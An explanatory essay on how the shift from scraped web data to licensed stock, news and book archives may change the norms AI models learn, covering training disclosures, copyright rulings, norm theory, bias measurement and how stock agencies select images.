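# How licensed and curated training data changes the norms and values AI models learn

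## From scraped web data to licensed archives

Generative AI models, which produce text or pictures on request, learn from very large collections of existing text and pictures. Until a few years ago, developers built those collections mostly from material copied automatically from public web pages. Some now replace or supplement that material with archives of stock photographs, news reports and books, used with the owners' permission. Copyright law is the main reason for the change. An archive assembled for sale depicts a different mix of people, jobs, homes and habits than the open web does, so a model trained on it may learn to treat different things as ordinary. How far that happens depends first on how much licensed material developers have used in training, and what other data they combined with it.

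### How a collection becomes a model

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds some of it to the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the real text. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly, then repeats this over trillions of tokens.

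Suppose a phrase appears many times in the collection, and the next word is "she" in 80% of cases and "he" in the other 20%. If the network gives "she" the probability p and "he" the rest, its average error is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8. The network therefore does best in training by matching the frequencies in its collection, even if they differ from frequencies elsewhere. Training always pushes real models towards these frequencies, but the match is never this exact, because models generalise across phrases and developers change the models' behaviour afterwards.

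Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. In the most common method, the training program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's request. Generators usually also use a text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers that the image network can use, and an autoencoder, which compresses pictures and expands them again. Developers often take both ready-made from other companies.

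Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, gave the US Senate an example in 2023 in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*. He wrote that if all the lawyers in the training data are men, a request for a lawyer will probably produce a man, even though women make up more than half of law graduates.

### Scrapes, agencies and licences

A web scrape is training data collected automatically from public web pages, without an agreement with each rights holder. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a public repository of such copies. Image scrapes usually include each picture's alt text, the short description in the page's code. Site owners can use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay out, and the large developers say they respect it.

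Stock agencies such as Getty Images, Shutterstock and Adobe Stock sell licences to stock images, which are photographs and illustrations made in advance for many buyers and uses, such as a bank's brochure or a dentist's website. Some also hold editorial collections of photographs of real events and people. Customers may use these for news and comment but not for advertising, which requires signed consent from the person in the picture (a model release). A collection of either kind becomes a licensed archive when its owner, or the owner's agent, grants permission to train on it, usually for payment.

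AI licensing agreements can differ in what they let the developer do with the content. Permission to train lets the developer use the content to adjust the model's parameters. Permission to retrieve, which the industry also calls grounding, lets the system look up an article and use it to answer a user's question. Permission to display lets the product show the article or picture itself. Retrieval and display can change what a user reads, but they don't change the model's learned frequencies.

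### What Adobe and Getty put into their generators

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which has separate fields for public datasets, licensed data, crawled data, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that developers have to disclose less about licensed data than about scraped data. They must describe the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, but for licensed material they need only report that contracts exist and whether these cover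 text, images, audio or video.

Even so, two image generators are fairly well documented. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Firefly Image Model 5, released in October 2025, reports more than 1 billion images and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video. Adobe licensed images and video commercially and used no crawler, but it did use OpenImages v7, a large public dataset of permissively licensed pictures. Between March 2023 and May 2024, it also searched photo-hosting, educational and museum sites for works in the public domain or under CC0, a licence by which creators give up their rights. It named Flickr as the main source. Adobe also said it had obtained private datasets outside ordinary commercial licences, but did not name them. It generated some training images with Firefly Image Model 5 and an internal model.

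Firefly's training data is more mixed than the usual description of it as a model trained on stock photography suggests. When a Flickr user gives up the rights to a holiday snapshot, anyone may use it, but no agency chose it because a customer might buy it. Adobe does not give the proportions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the collection passed through a commercial archive.

Getty's image generator comes closer to being trained only on licensed data. Getty Images (2026) reports a training set of 479 million images, all licensed from Getty and other suppliers, with no public datasets, crawled data, user data or synthetic data. Getty deliberately excluded public figures, harmful material and copyrighted fictional characters, and every picture comes with a release for commercial use. Getty also describes the images as diverse in culture, ethnicity, age, gender and place, but gives no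 counts.

The underlying model is Fibo Lite, from the Tel Aviv company Bria. According to Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Bria trained its own weights only on the licensed images, but the model also includes two components from other companies. The text encoder is SmolLM3-3B, an open model that the company Hugging Face trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reasoning data. The autoencoder comes from Alibaba, which has published no summary of its training content. Bria uses both components unchanged and makes no claim about where their data came from. It also used other companies' AI models to write the captions for the 479 million pictures. Under the Commission's instructions, AI-written captions do not count as synthetic data, so Bria, like Getty, can answer "no" in that field.

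These details matter for tracing a model's habits back to an archive. The licensed pictures determine which nurses and kitchens the generator has learned from. But a language model generated the caption for each picture, and a web-trained encoder places "nurse" closer to some words than to others before the image network runs. The encoder's influence is visible in language coverage. Bria's long structured captions are all in English, and the company links support for requests in other languages to SmolLM3. A skew in the output of a "fully licensed" generator could therefore come from the archive, the captions or the encoder, and the two disclosures don't give enough information to tell which.

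Licensed archives can also contain AI-generated images. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on such images, including some from Midjourney, a rival generator. Adobe put their share at about 5%, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training*. Contributors had made the images with AI tools and submitted them to Adobe Stock, the library Adobe used for training. Adobe replied that all of them had gone through moderation, but the checks it listed were for trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. Those checks were about rights, so a synthetic image of an office worker with no logo on her shirt would pass.

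At the time, Midjourney had never revealed its sources. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) now lists more than 1 billion images, including some crawled from the web. If its earlier models also learned from scraped pictures, as many suspected, then some of what Firefly learned from a licensed archive came indirectly from the web. Adobe's newer summary does not show whether this has continued, because its field for synthetic data covers only images that Adobe made or commissioned. AI pictures from stock contributors would count as licensed content. Bria has a stronger rule than Adobe's and requires suppliers to guarantee that their images are human-made, though the rule's effectiveness depends on the suppliers' word and Bria's periodic audits.

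### News and book deals, and what they permit

For text, the change is visible in a run of agreements between AI companies and publishers. In December 2025, Meta signed seven multi-year deals, with partners including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today. In March 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a three-year agreement between Meta and News Corp worth up to $50 million a year. Meta's latest deal is with the magazine group Condé Nast, as Davies (2026) reported on 30 November in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Anthropic had long argued that US law already allowed its training. It first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, only in autumn 2026, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*.

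It is often unclear what AI companies are buying. Davies describes the December deals as bringing publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model, which could mean training, retrieval or both. An executive at People Inc. called its deal "all-you-can-eat" flat access, and the partners have disclosed little else. One publishing consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism would suit Meta's shopping features. If that is Meta's motive, the licensed content will lean towards writing that helps to sell things, although shopping features could retrieve that content without the model being trained on it.

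Getty's agreement with OpenAI is much clearer. *OpenAI signs deal to show Getty's images in ChatGPT results* (Fielding, 2026) reported on 22 June 2026 that Getty's pictures would appear in ChatGPT, and the companies announced the deal as a display partnership. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) points out that the deal gives OpenAI no right to train on the pictures. Getty has a commercial reason for that limit, since it sells its own image generator and does not want to improve a competitor's. An earlier Getty deal with the search company Perplexity follows the same pattern. The OpenAI deal is therefore not evidence that Getty's archive has shaped OpenAI's image model.

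Such contracts may even stop covering training. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who keeps a log of AI licensing deals, had recorded 99 by September 2026 and finds that training is becoming less common in them. In November Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence that divides money among publishers according to use. Deck (2026) explains in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that the formula counts grounding, retrieval and display, and whether the product credits the publisher. This kind of licence rewards articles that answer current questions and gives developers little reason to buy forty years of back issues, the kind of purchase that would change what a model treats as usual.

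Some archives do go into training. Gould writes that agreements with press publishers, including the Associated Press and Reuters, have mostly been for training, and that Shutterstock has sought partnerships with Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The sellers are mostly large, so a developer that relies on licences gets mostly what big rights holders own. In surveys by DACS, a British society that collects royalties for artists, 96% of visual artists said they had given no permission for AI training, and nearly two-thirds did not know whether anyone had used their work.

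Books have also entered training data without a licence. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "acquired physical texts" as a separate source. Buying a book does not give the company the author's permission to train on it, but a publisher has selected and edited the text, so the norms in such a collection are closer to those in a licensed archive than to those in scraped data.

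### The rulings behind the deals

Developers license data partly because they do not know what data courts will let them use for free. Rao explained in the 2023 Senate answers that Adobe had chosen licensed images for the first Firefly to limit its legal risk while the law was unsettled. Rao added that the narrower dataset had required extra engineering and testing to reduce bias. Adobe was also asking Congress for easier access to data, so it had an interest in stressing the extra work. Still, this is an early admission from a developer that licensed data brought its own representation problem.

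Three years on, the law remains unsettled. In the United States, the dispute is over fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, the trial judge held that training on books could be fair use but that acquiring pirated copies was infringement, and Anthropic settled in 2025. The lawyer Rebecca Newman, in *The importance of what the Anthropic settlement is not*, argues that the settlement has little bearing on training, though some commentators took it as the end of free training data. The judge's distinction supports Newman's reading, because it gives developers a reason to buy their books but does not require them to license them. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters'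 legal database, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026).

In Britain, Getty sued Stability AI for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without consent. The High Court rejected most of Getty's claims in November 2025. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal a year later, though Pinsent Masons warns in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that the judgment will leave gaps. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe news publishers' copyright, Law360 reported in *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns a model's output, so a developer could respond with output filters or a display licence without changing its training data.

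### How far the shift has gone

A few image generators have moved almost entirely away from scraped data. The leading language models have done so only partly, and their developers mostly keep the extent secret. Many image models fall somewhere in between. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) describes a mix of licensed pictures and a crawl weighted towards a handful of large social platforms and image hosts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists public internet data, partners' data, and material from users and trainers.

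| Developer and model | Images in training | Commercial licences | Crawler | Public datasets | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images, generator built on Bria | 479 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adobe, Firefly Image Model 5 | Over 1 billion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.5 | Over 1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney, image and video models | Over 1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
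| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Over 1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Over 1 billion | "Other" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers later releases in that model's lifecycle, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" when asked whether it had signed commercial licensing agreements. It said its partnerships may include display rights, access to non-public material such as archives, or both, and that it does not enter them solely to get data that is already public. Its training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens and includes Common Crawl and data from its own crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic reports the same size range and also combines Common Crawl with data from its own crawler. In July 2026, some months before its Associated Press deal, it answered "yes" on licensed text and images. If that deal was its first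 with a news publisher, the earlier licences must have covered other material. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is no more specific, listing commercially licensed data alongside crawled, public and user data.

Getty, whose images are all licensed, is the only developer in the table that states what share of its collection is licensed. A licensed archive might make up a thousandth of a language model's text or a tenth, and developers might repeat it several times in training because they consider it high quality. This missing information makes it hard to show that licensing has already changed the norms leading language models learn.

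More AI providers now publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 only four had done so, all makers of small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by the same researchers (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), presents a method for grading the summaries. Their public tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that still lack one. Bria's FIBO gets an A+ for usefulness and Firefly a B+, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both get a D+. When enforcement began, the group had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*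 (2026). California has its own disclosure law, but the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were just as general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

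## What it means for a model to absorb a norm

Suppose a developer replaces its scraped pictures with a licensed archive, and the new model draws nurses differently from the old one. An observer might say that the archive shows more women as nurses, that the model associates nursing with women, that it draws nurses as women unless told otherwise, that it believes most nurses are women, or that it believes nurses should be women. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the earlier ones can be true when the later ones are false.

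### From a count to a norm

Coders can count how often something appears in the training pictures without running a model. A learned association is a property of the trained network, for example that the word "nurse" raises the probability it gives to "she". A default output is what the model produces when the request leaves a feature, such as gender, unspecified. A descriptive norm is a belief about what people commonly do, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve or disapprove of. A model's "belief" can mean simply an answer that stays the same when the question is reworded, which leaves open whether the model believes anything in the human sense.

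The distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms comes from social psychology. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated the "is" meaning of "norm" (what people do) from the "ought" meaning (what people approve of), and credited Deutsch and Gerard (1955) with the idea that each motivates people differently. A descriptive norm gives people information, because something everyone does is probably sensible. An injunctive norm motivates them through the prospect of approval or punishment. People easily confuse the two because what others approve of is often also what they do.

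Littering let Cialdini and colleagues separate what people do from what they approve of, since most people disapprove of it even where it is common. They put handbills on the windscreens of 139 hospital visitors in a parking garage, which they had either cleaned or strewn with rubbish. In the dirty garage 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, against 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice first drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. The researchers also predicted that a single piece of litter in a clean place would reduce littering by making the cleanness more noticeable. This prediction has held up less well. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter on this research, a 2021 replication confirmed that surroundings matter but found that even one piece of litter can lead people to add their own.

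Like the garage floor, a training archive carries plenty of evidence about what people do. A smile or a flattering caption can also hint at approval, but a count of who appears in the archive doesn't show what people approve of.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri draws a slightly different distinction, as the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) explain. In her account, following a social norm depends on expecting others to behave a certain way and on believing that they think one ought to. Both of these are beliefs about other people, and holding a value requires something more. Someone can know that the neighbours disapprove of male nurses, for example, without sharing the disapproval.

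### When a preference counts as a value

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) lists the features of values that psychologists generally agree on. A value is a belief about desirable goals or conduct that applies across situations, guides how people choose and evaluate, and has a rank among their other values. By this definition, independence is a value and a preference for blue ties is not. For a model, the usable part of the definition is a stable disposition to judge or choose.

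It is difficult to decide how stable a norm must be before we can say a model has absorbed it. Many tests of stability only reword the question or swap the order of the answers. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead. Five language models chose between pairs of options, either when asked directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. One experiment ranked 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. For 77% of the combinations of country and trait, the ranking differed significantly between at least two of the tasks. In another experiment, the models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

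Some of a model's character persists across personas. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models under five sets of instructions, including a "utilitarian" and a "corporate" persona, and attributed 79% of the variation to the persona and 21% to the model. A fair standard is therefore that a value should keep its direction across tasks and personas, even if its strength varies. A preference that appears only when the model is asked a question without other context does not meet this standard.

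### Four things a model might do

A model that can draw pictures and answer questions might be trained on an archive in which 80% of the nurses are women, while in the country where its users live, 88% of nurses are women.

If an image generator draws every nurse as a woman, that is a default output. A tester could establish it by collecting several hundred pictures from differently worded requests that don't mention gender. The result would not show that the model has learned that all nurses are women, because models can exaggerate the patterns they learn. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Image generators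 work differently, but they can exaggerate too. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which about 10% of the "engineers" a model drew were women, compared with 25% in its training data.

The opposite error is also possible. If the developer corrects the output, for example by inserting "male" into some requests, the pictures may look balanced even though the learned association is unchanged. To detect it, a tester would have to switch off the correction or examine the network itself.

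A model's defaults may even mix what is usual with what is desirable. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for 36 everyday quantities. For 24 of them, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average. But the spontaneous numbers were mostly small whatever the question (3.7 for calories in a day), and the ideal was usually below the average, so a habit of giving small numbers could explain much of the pattern. Their test with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing because they could make either long or short hours the healthy choice, and they report a shift towards the ideal there as well.

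When a model outputs "most nurses are women," it expresses a descriptive norm, and in this country the statement is true. A tester would ask for the percentage in several wordings and compare the answers with employment statistics. A correct answer is weak evidence that the model learned this from the archive, since it could have learned it from text. A matched comparison, in which two models differ only in their training data, would give better evidence. If the model trained on the archive gave a figure near 80% and the other model gave one near 88%, the archive would be the likely cause of the difference.

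A model's statement that nurses ought to be women could be a report of what people approve of, which is an injunctive norm, or a judgement of the model's own. The tester should ask separately what most people think and what is right. Errors about what people approve of may also reflect poor prediction. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models predict injunctive norms less accurately than descriptive norms, which concern what people do, among both close contacts and acquaintances. If models generally learn what people do more easily than what they approve of, a skewed archive is more likely to distort their descriptions than their moral claims.

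**The model advises a man against nursing.** This behaviour comes closest to a value because the model is influencing a choice. But one reply isn't enough to establish a value, since the advice might rest on the man's exam results, or on a descriptive norm, as when the model warns him that he would be in a small minority. The tester would send the same letter from a woman with the same qualifications, then repeat the comparison across tasks and personas. A disposition to discourage men that persisted across these tests would count as a value.

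Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, ran a large test of this kind. They wrote 697 scenarios with two equally qualified candidates, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. They asked six models which candidate was likely to do better and which one should. The main score is the share of equal verdicts on the "should" question minus the share on the "likely" question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 because it often predicted unequal treatment but recommended equal treatment, which shows that a model can describe a disparity without recommending it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 and gave equal verdicts on most questions of both kinds.

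The same experiment shows how easily a tester can mistake the effect of list order for a value. When Sonnet 4.6 did recommend one candidate over the other, it mostly picked the privileged one, who always came first in the list. Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order and found that the model favored whoever came first.

### Over-represented compared with what?

"Over-represented" needs a comparison. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) follows a sensible rule: it uses the word only where it has named a reference distribution, the set of shares that serves as the yardstick. The usual measure is the representation ratio, which *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) applied to characters in stories written by language models:

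representation ratio = group's share in the archive or output ÷ group's share in the reference distribution

A ratio above 1 means over-representation, and one below 1 means under-representation. Men are 20% of the nurses in the invented archive. The table compares that share with four invented references.

| Reference distribution | Men's share | Ratio | Men in the archive are |
|---|---|---|---|
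| Population | 49% | 0.41 | under-represented |
| Nursing workforce | 12% | 1.67 | over-represented |
| Equal split | 50% | 0.40 | under-represented |
| Web scrape being replaced | 30% | 0.67 | under-represented |

A critic who wants nursing to look open to everyone can say that the archive shows too few men, the agency that sells it can reply that it shows a higher share of men than most hospitals employ, and both will have counted correctly. The same conflict arises with AI-generated pictures of eye doctors. Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, found women in 31% of these pictures, which is above their 27% share of the US profession but well below half.

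The population is a natural reference for pictures of "a person", but less so for pictures of a job that only some people do. Comparing pictures of a job with its workforce, or pictures of a habit with the people who have it, tests whether the archive is accurate. An equal split expresses an ideal, and it depends on the categories, since each age group should get half if there are two and a third if there are three. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) points out that data cannot both mirror a skewed population and represent its groups equally. Smith and colleagues therefore distinguish "bias", a measured gap, from "fairness", a judgement about what the output should be. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), Nizam and Davis go further and let the user of an image generator choose the target, arguing that no single target suits every purpose.

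The web scrape is the only one of the four references that isolates the effect of licensing. In the table, switching from the scrape to the archive cuts men's share by a third, even though the archive still shows more men than the workforce has. The scrape is also the hardest reference to obtain, because developers disclose little about what they scrape.

Ratios can also make the same gap look acceptable for one group and not for another. Some medical researchers, as in *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery*, treat any ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate. Measured against the workforce, men in the archive have a ratio of 1.67, which is outside that range, while women have 80 ÷ 88 = 0.91, which is within it. Both shares differ from the workforce by eight percentage points, so it is safer to report the shares as well. The reference may also be skewed.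 *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* compares trial participants with recorded rates of disease, but warns that those rates depend on who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis.

### The argument in four premises

The case that licensed data changes the norms models learn runs as follows:

1. Licensed archives differ in content from the web scrapes they replace or supplement.
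2. Models trained on the archives reproduce the difference.
3. What the models reproduce works as a norm in their behaviour, affecting what they describe as usual, judge acceptable or recommend.
4. Later training does not remove it.

The full conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion only about 41%. Part of the argument can still hold if one premise is false. For example, if archives change what models draw but not what they advise, licensing matters for representation but much less for values.

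Premise 1 requires evidence that an archive differs from the web scrape. Showing that it differs from the population is not enough, because if the scrape has the same skew, switching to the archive won't change that skew. Premise 2 requires matched comparisons, since captions and ready-made text encoders bring in patterns from other sources.

Researchers who study human audiences often take something like premise 3 from theories of behaviour. For instance, Dinour and Shefchik (2024) studied stock pictures of breastfeeding in *Representation Matters* partly because media can shape what viewers find acceptable. The premise needs separate evidence for models, and the gap that Bhargava and colleagues found between predictions and recommendations is a reason not to assume it.

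Premise 4 concerns post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers use examples, ratings or written principles to shape a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each pair consisting of the same model before and after this stage. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the earlier version predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The later version usually did better on one-round games, where people stay closer to what theory prescribes. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models from what people do towards what people endorse. But they use "normative" for both what people approve of and what game theory prescribes, which can differ, so their results support the move away from observed behaviour better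 than the move towards approved behaviour.

Jang and colleagues found an effect that could strengthen the archive's influence. In OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every training stage, answers strayed further from the requested distribution after each step of post-training. The average distance rose from 0.24 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Neither study traced a norm back to an archive, but together they suggest that post-training could weaken a skew in a model's advice while making its default outputs more uniform. Premise 4 may therefore hold for the nurses a model draws but not for the careers it recommends.

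## How an archive decides what gets in

The argument's first premise is that licensed archives differ in content from web scrapes. Whether they do depends on how pictures get into each kind of collection. Photographers, models, agency staff and customers each made small choices that affected which pictures ended up among the 479 million behind Getty's generator, and no one chose the set as a whole. Agencies publish many of their rules, but there is much less evidence on how each rule changes the mix of people and scenes. For several rules, the effect is inferred from costs and incentives.

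### From the photographer's plan to the search page

Most stock photographers take a picture first and hope to sell it afterwards. In Digiday's *In the Age of Instagram, how does stock photography compete*, an article sponsored by the agency iStock, one photographer says an average shoot costs about $4,000 and expects to earn it back in about three years. Another checks the download figures every morning. A photographer interviewed by Behance, a site for creative portfolios, says he never thinks about art when he shoots. Photographers who work this way have good reason to repeat what sold last year. Mayes, an industry insider, complains in *Stock Photography* of millions of copies of the same thing, with "minor stylistic and ethnic adjustments". The same incentive discourages political subjects. According to the design magazine Eye (1994), photographers in 1920s Germany who worked without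 a commission tended to avoid politics, because they could sell a generic picture to either a liberal or a conservative publication.

Expected sales therefore lead photographers to supply more pictures of subjects with many possible buyers and fewer of other subjects. The photographers' accounts document this motive, but not the size of its effect. The market does not always favour conventional pictures. Aiello and Woodhouse (2016), in *When corporations come to define the visual politics of gender*, quote a Getty art director saying that pictures of girls jumping in muddy puddles and boys playing with teddy bears had become bestsellers.

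Cost also affects which pictures photographers take. *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI* (Wolff, 2025) lists the expenses of a commissioned shoot: location and travel, equipment, assistants, stylists, models and post-production. A photographer who uses friends, children and a borrowed office avoids many of them. Some of the Getty photographers interviewed for Aiello and Woodhouse's research did this, while others cast models or looked for real engineers and boat builders. The archive therefore probably has many pictures of professional models, photographers' acquaintances and rooms that are free to use, and few of workplaces that are remote, dangerous or closed to visitors. This is an inference, since neither source has data on the pictures photographers didn't take.

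The model release requirement then excludes anyone who can't or won't sign. Getty Images requires releases for identifiable people and for property in its training pictures. The rule is well documented, but its effect on the mix of pictures is not. It should remove most strangers in the street, most crowds, and people with a reason to avoid being identified. It should also increase the share of people who know they are being photographed for sale and can pose accordingly.

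Moderation removes more pictures. Getty's training summary describes an automated filter against "harmful material" without defining the term. The filter presumably removes pornography and gore, and it may also remove pictures of surgical scars or breastfeeding. Some agencies are much more selective and choose pictures by taste. Disegno's *Stock Creep* describes Stills, an agency for designers that accepts fewer than one in 200 of the photographers who apply and may then publish only 200 of every 1,000 pictures they submit. The magazine's reporter searched it for "work", expecting delirious office staff, and found a leatherworker's bench, construction sites and beekeepers. One search is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agency's taste can change how its archive depicts work.

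Getty's ban on public figures, combined with the need for releases, keeps out most editorial images, and so most pictures of elections, strikes, funerals and wars. Staged versions can still get in, such as photos of models holding blank placards.

Keywords affect who finds a picture, though not whether the archive accepts it. They can also affect what a model learns to call it, if the developer trains on them. Wolff explains that they cover ethnicity, gender, age and clothing as well as mood and concept. Contributors write many of the keywords, and some labels describe things the picture doesn't show. Cabinet (2006) gives the example of a baby picture of the archivist Otto Bettmann whose categories identify him as Jewish, although nothing in the picture does. Other labels are plainly wrong. Aiello and Woodhouse found portraits of a long-haired woman in feminine clothes titled "Transgender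 man". These labels may have little effect on Getty's generator, because Bria had other AI models write its captions.

Finally, search engines at stock agencies rank pictures partly by past downloads, so customers see popular pictures first, download them, and keep them popular. In *How Getty and Shutterstock are combating algorithmic bias* (Barnett, 2021), Getty's head of data science acknowledged that downloads of stereotyped pictures affect the results that many other users see. The loop is therefore well documented for customers, but it affects training less directly, because a developer that licenses the whole archive gets the unpopular pictures too. Ranking can still change the training set if photographers copy the bestsellers or if the developer licenses only popular pictures, but both effects are inferred.

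The same reasoning applies to the collections that agencies create to correct stereotypes. Getty launched the Lean In Collection in 2014 to show more women and girls in leadership roles. Marketers told Barnett that such additions do little while the ranking still favours older pictures. But in a training set, a Lean In picture that nobody downloads can count as much as a bestseller. The difficulty is that the collection is small, at just over 7,000 images, or about 0.0015% of 479 million, according to Aiello and Woodhouse.

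### The arithmetic of selection

A simple formula shows how such filters change a group's share:

share in archive = (share in the world × chance of passing) ÷ (the same product, summed over all groups)

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and a picture of one of its members has a 0.25 chance of reaching the archive, compared with 0.5 for a picture of anyone else. The group contributes 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 and everyone else contributes 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the group's share of the archive is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or 11.1%. Its representation ratio relative to the population is 0.56.

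Only the group's chance of acceptance relative to everyone else's matters. If the archive became ten times stricter with everyone, the group would still be 11.1% of it. Small disadvantages also multiply. If each of seven filters passed the group's pictures at 90% of the rate for everyone else, the combined relative rate would be 0.9 to the power of seven, or 0.48, and the group would make up 10.7% of the archive, though no single filter would look especially unfair. Copying the archive would reduce the group's share further. If photographers matched their next pictures to the 11.1% already in the archive, and those pictures passed at the original rates of 0.25 and 0.5, the group's share of the newly accepted pictures would be 5.9%.

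The formula assumes one candidate picture per person, but a professional model may appear in thousands, so "chance of passing" is better read as the average number of pictures per person that reach the archive. A "group" can also be a combination, such as fathers in offices, which matters when people get through the filters in some settings but not others. Counting the pictures in the finished archive shows only the combined effect of the filters, not whether an 11.1% share came from casting, releases or moderation.

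### Why stock pictures look generic

Media scholars explain the look of stock photography mainly by how the industry makes money. Paul Frosh, who helped establish the subject, studied it as a system of production in *Inside the image factory* (2001), using the trade's own terms "success" and "meaning". According to the publisher's description of Frosh's *The image factory* (2003), the industry produces about 70% of the images that define consumer culture. Wolff, who writes from the industry's side, says the business is founded on licensing one picture for many purposes. A picture that could illustrate a pension, a holiday or a hearing aid has more potential buyers than one that could only illustrate a particular day in a particular city. Adobe similarly tells photographers that stock pictures usually aren't tied to a place or time.

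In *Industrial ekphrasis*, Frosh argues that words also help to create commercial photographs and then move them through the industry. A photographer who wants a picture to appear in searches for "teamwork" has to make one that a stranger will recognise as teamwork, which favours familiar signs over unusual ones.

David Machin's 2004 article on image banks, *Building the world's visual language*, describes the visual results. As Aiello and Woodhouse summarise it, stock photographs tend to show types of people, identified by props and typical attributes such as an engineer's hard hat, against muted backgrounds with little context. Machin and Anders Hansen later extended the argument to political issues in *Visually branding the environment* (2008). They studied a Getty collection that the company promoted by describing green issues as a "marketing opportunity", and concluded that the pictures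 and their search terms reshaped the subject to suit branding.

The smiles and optimism in these pictures plausibly have a similar commercial explanation. Advertising agencies and companies buy many of the pictures to promote something, and few of these buyers want to show a disappointed customer. The explanation is weaker for pictures sold to illustrate news about debt or illness.

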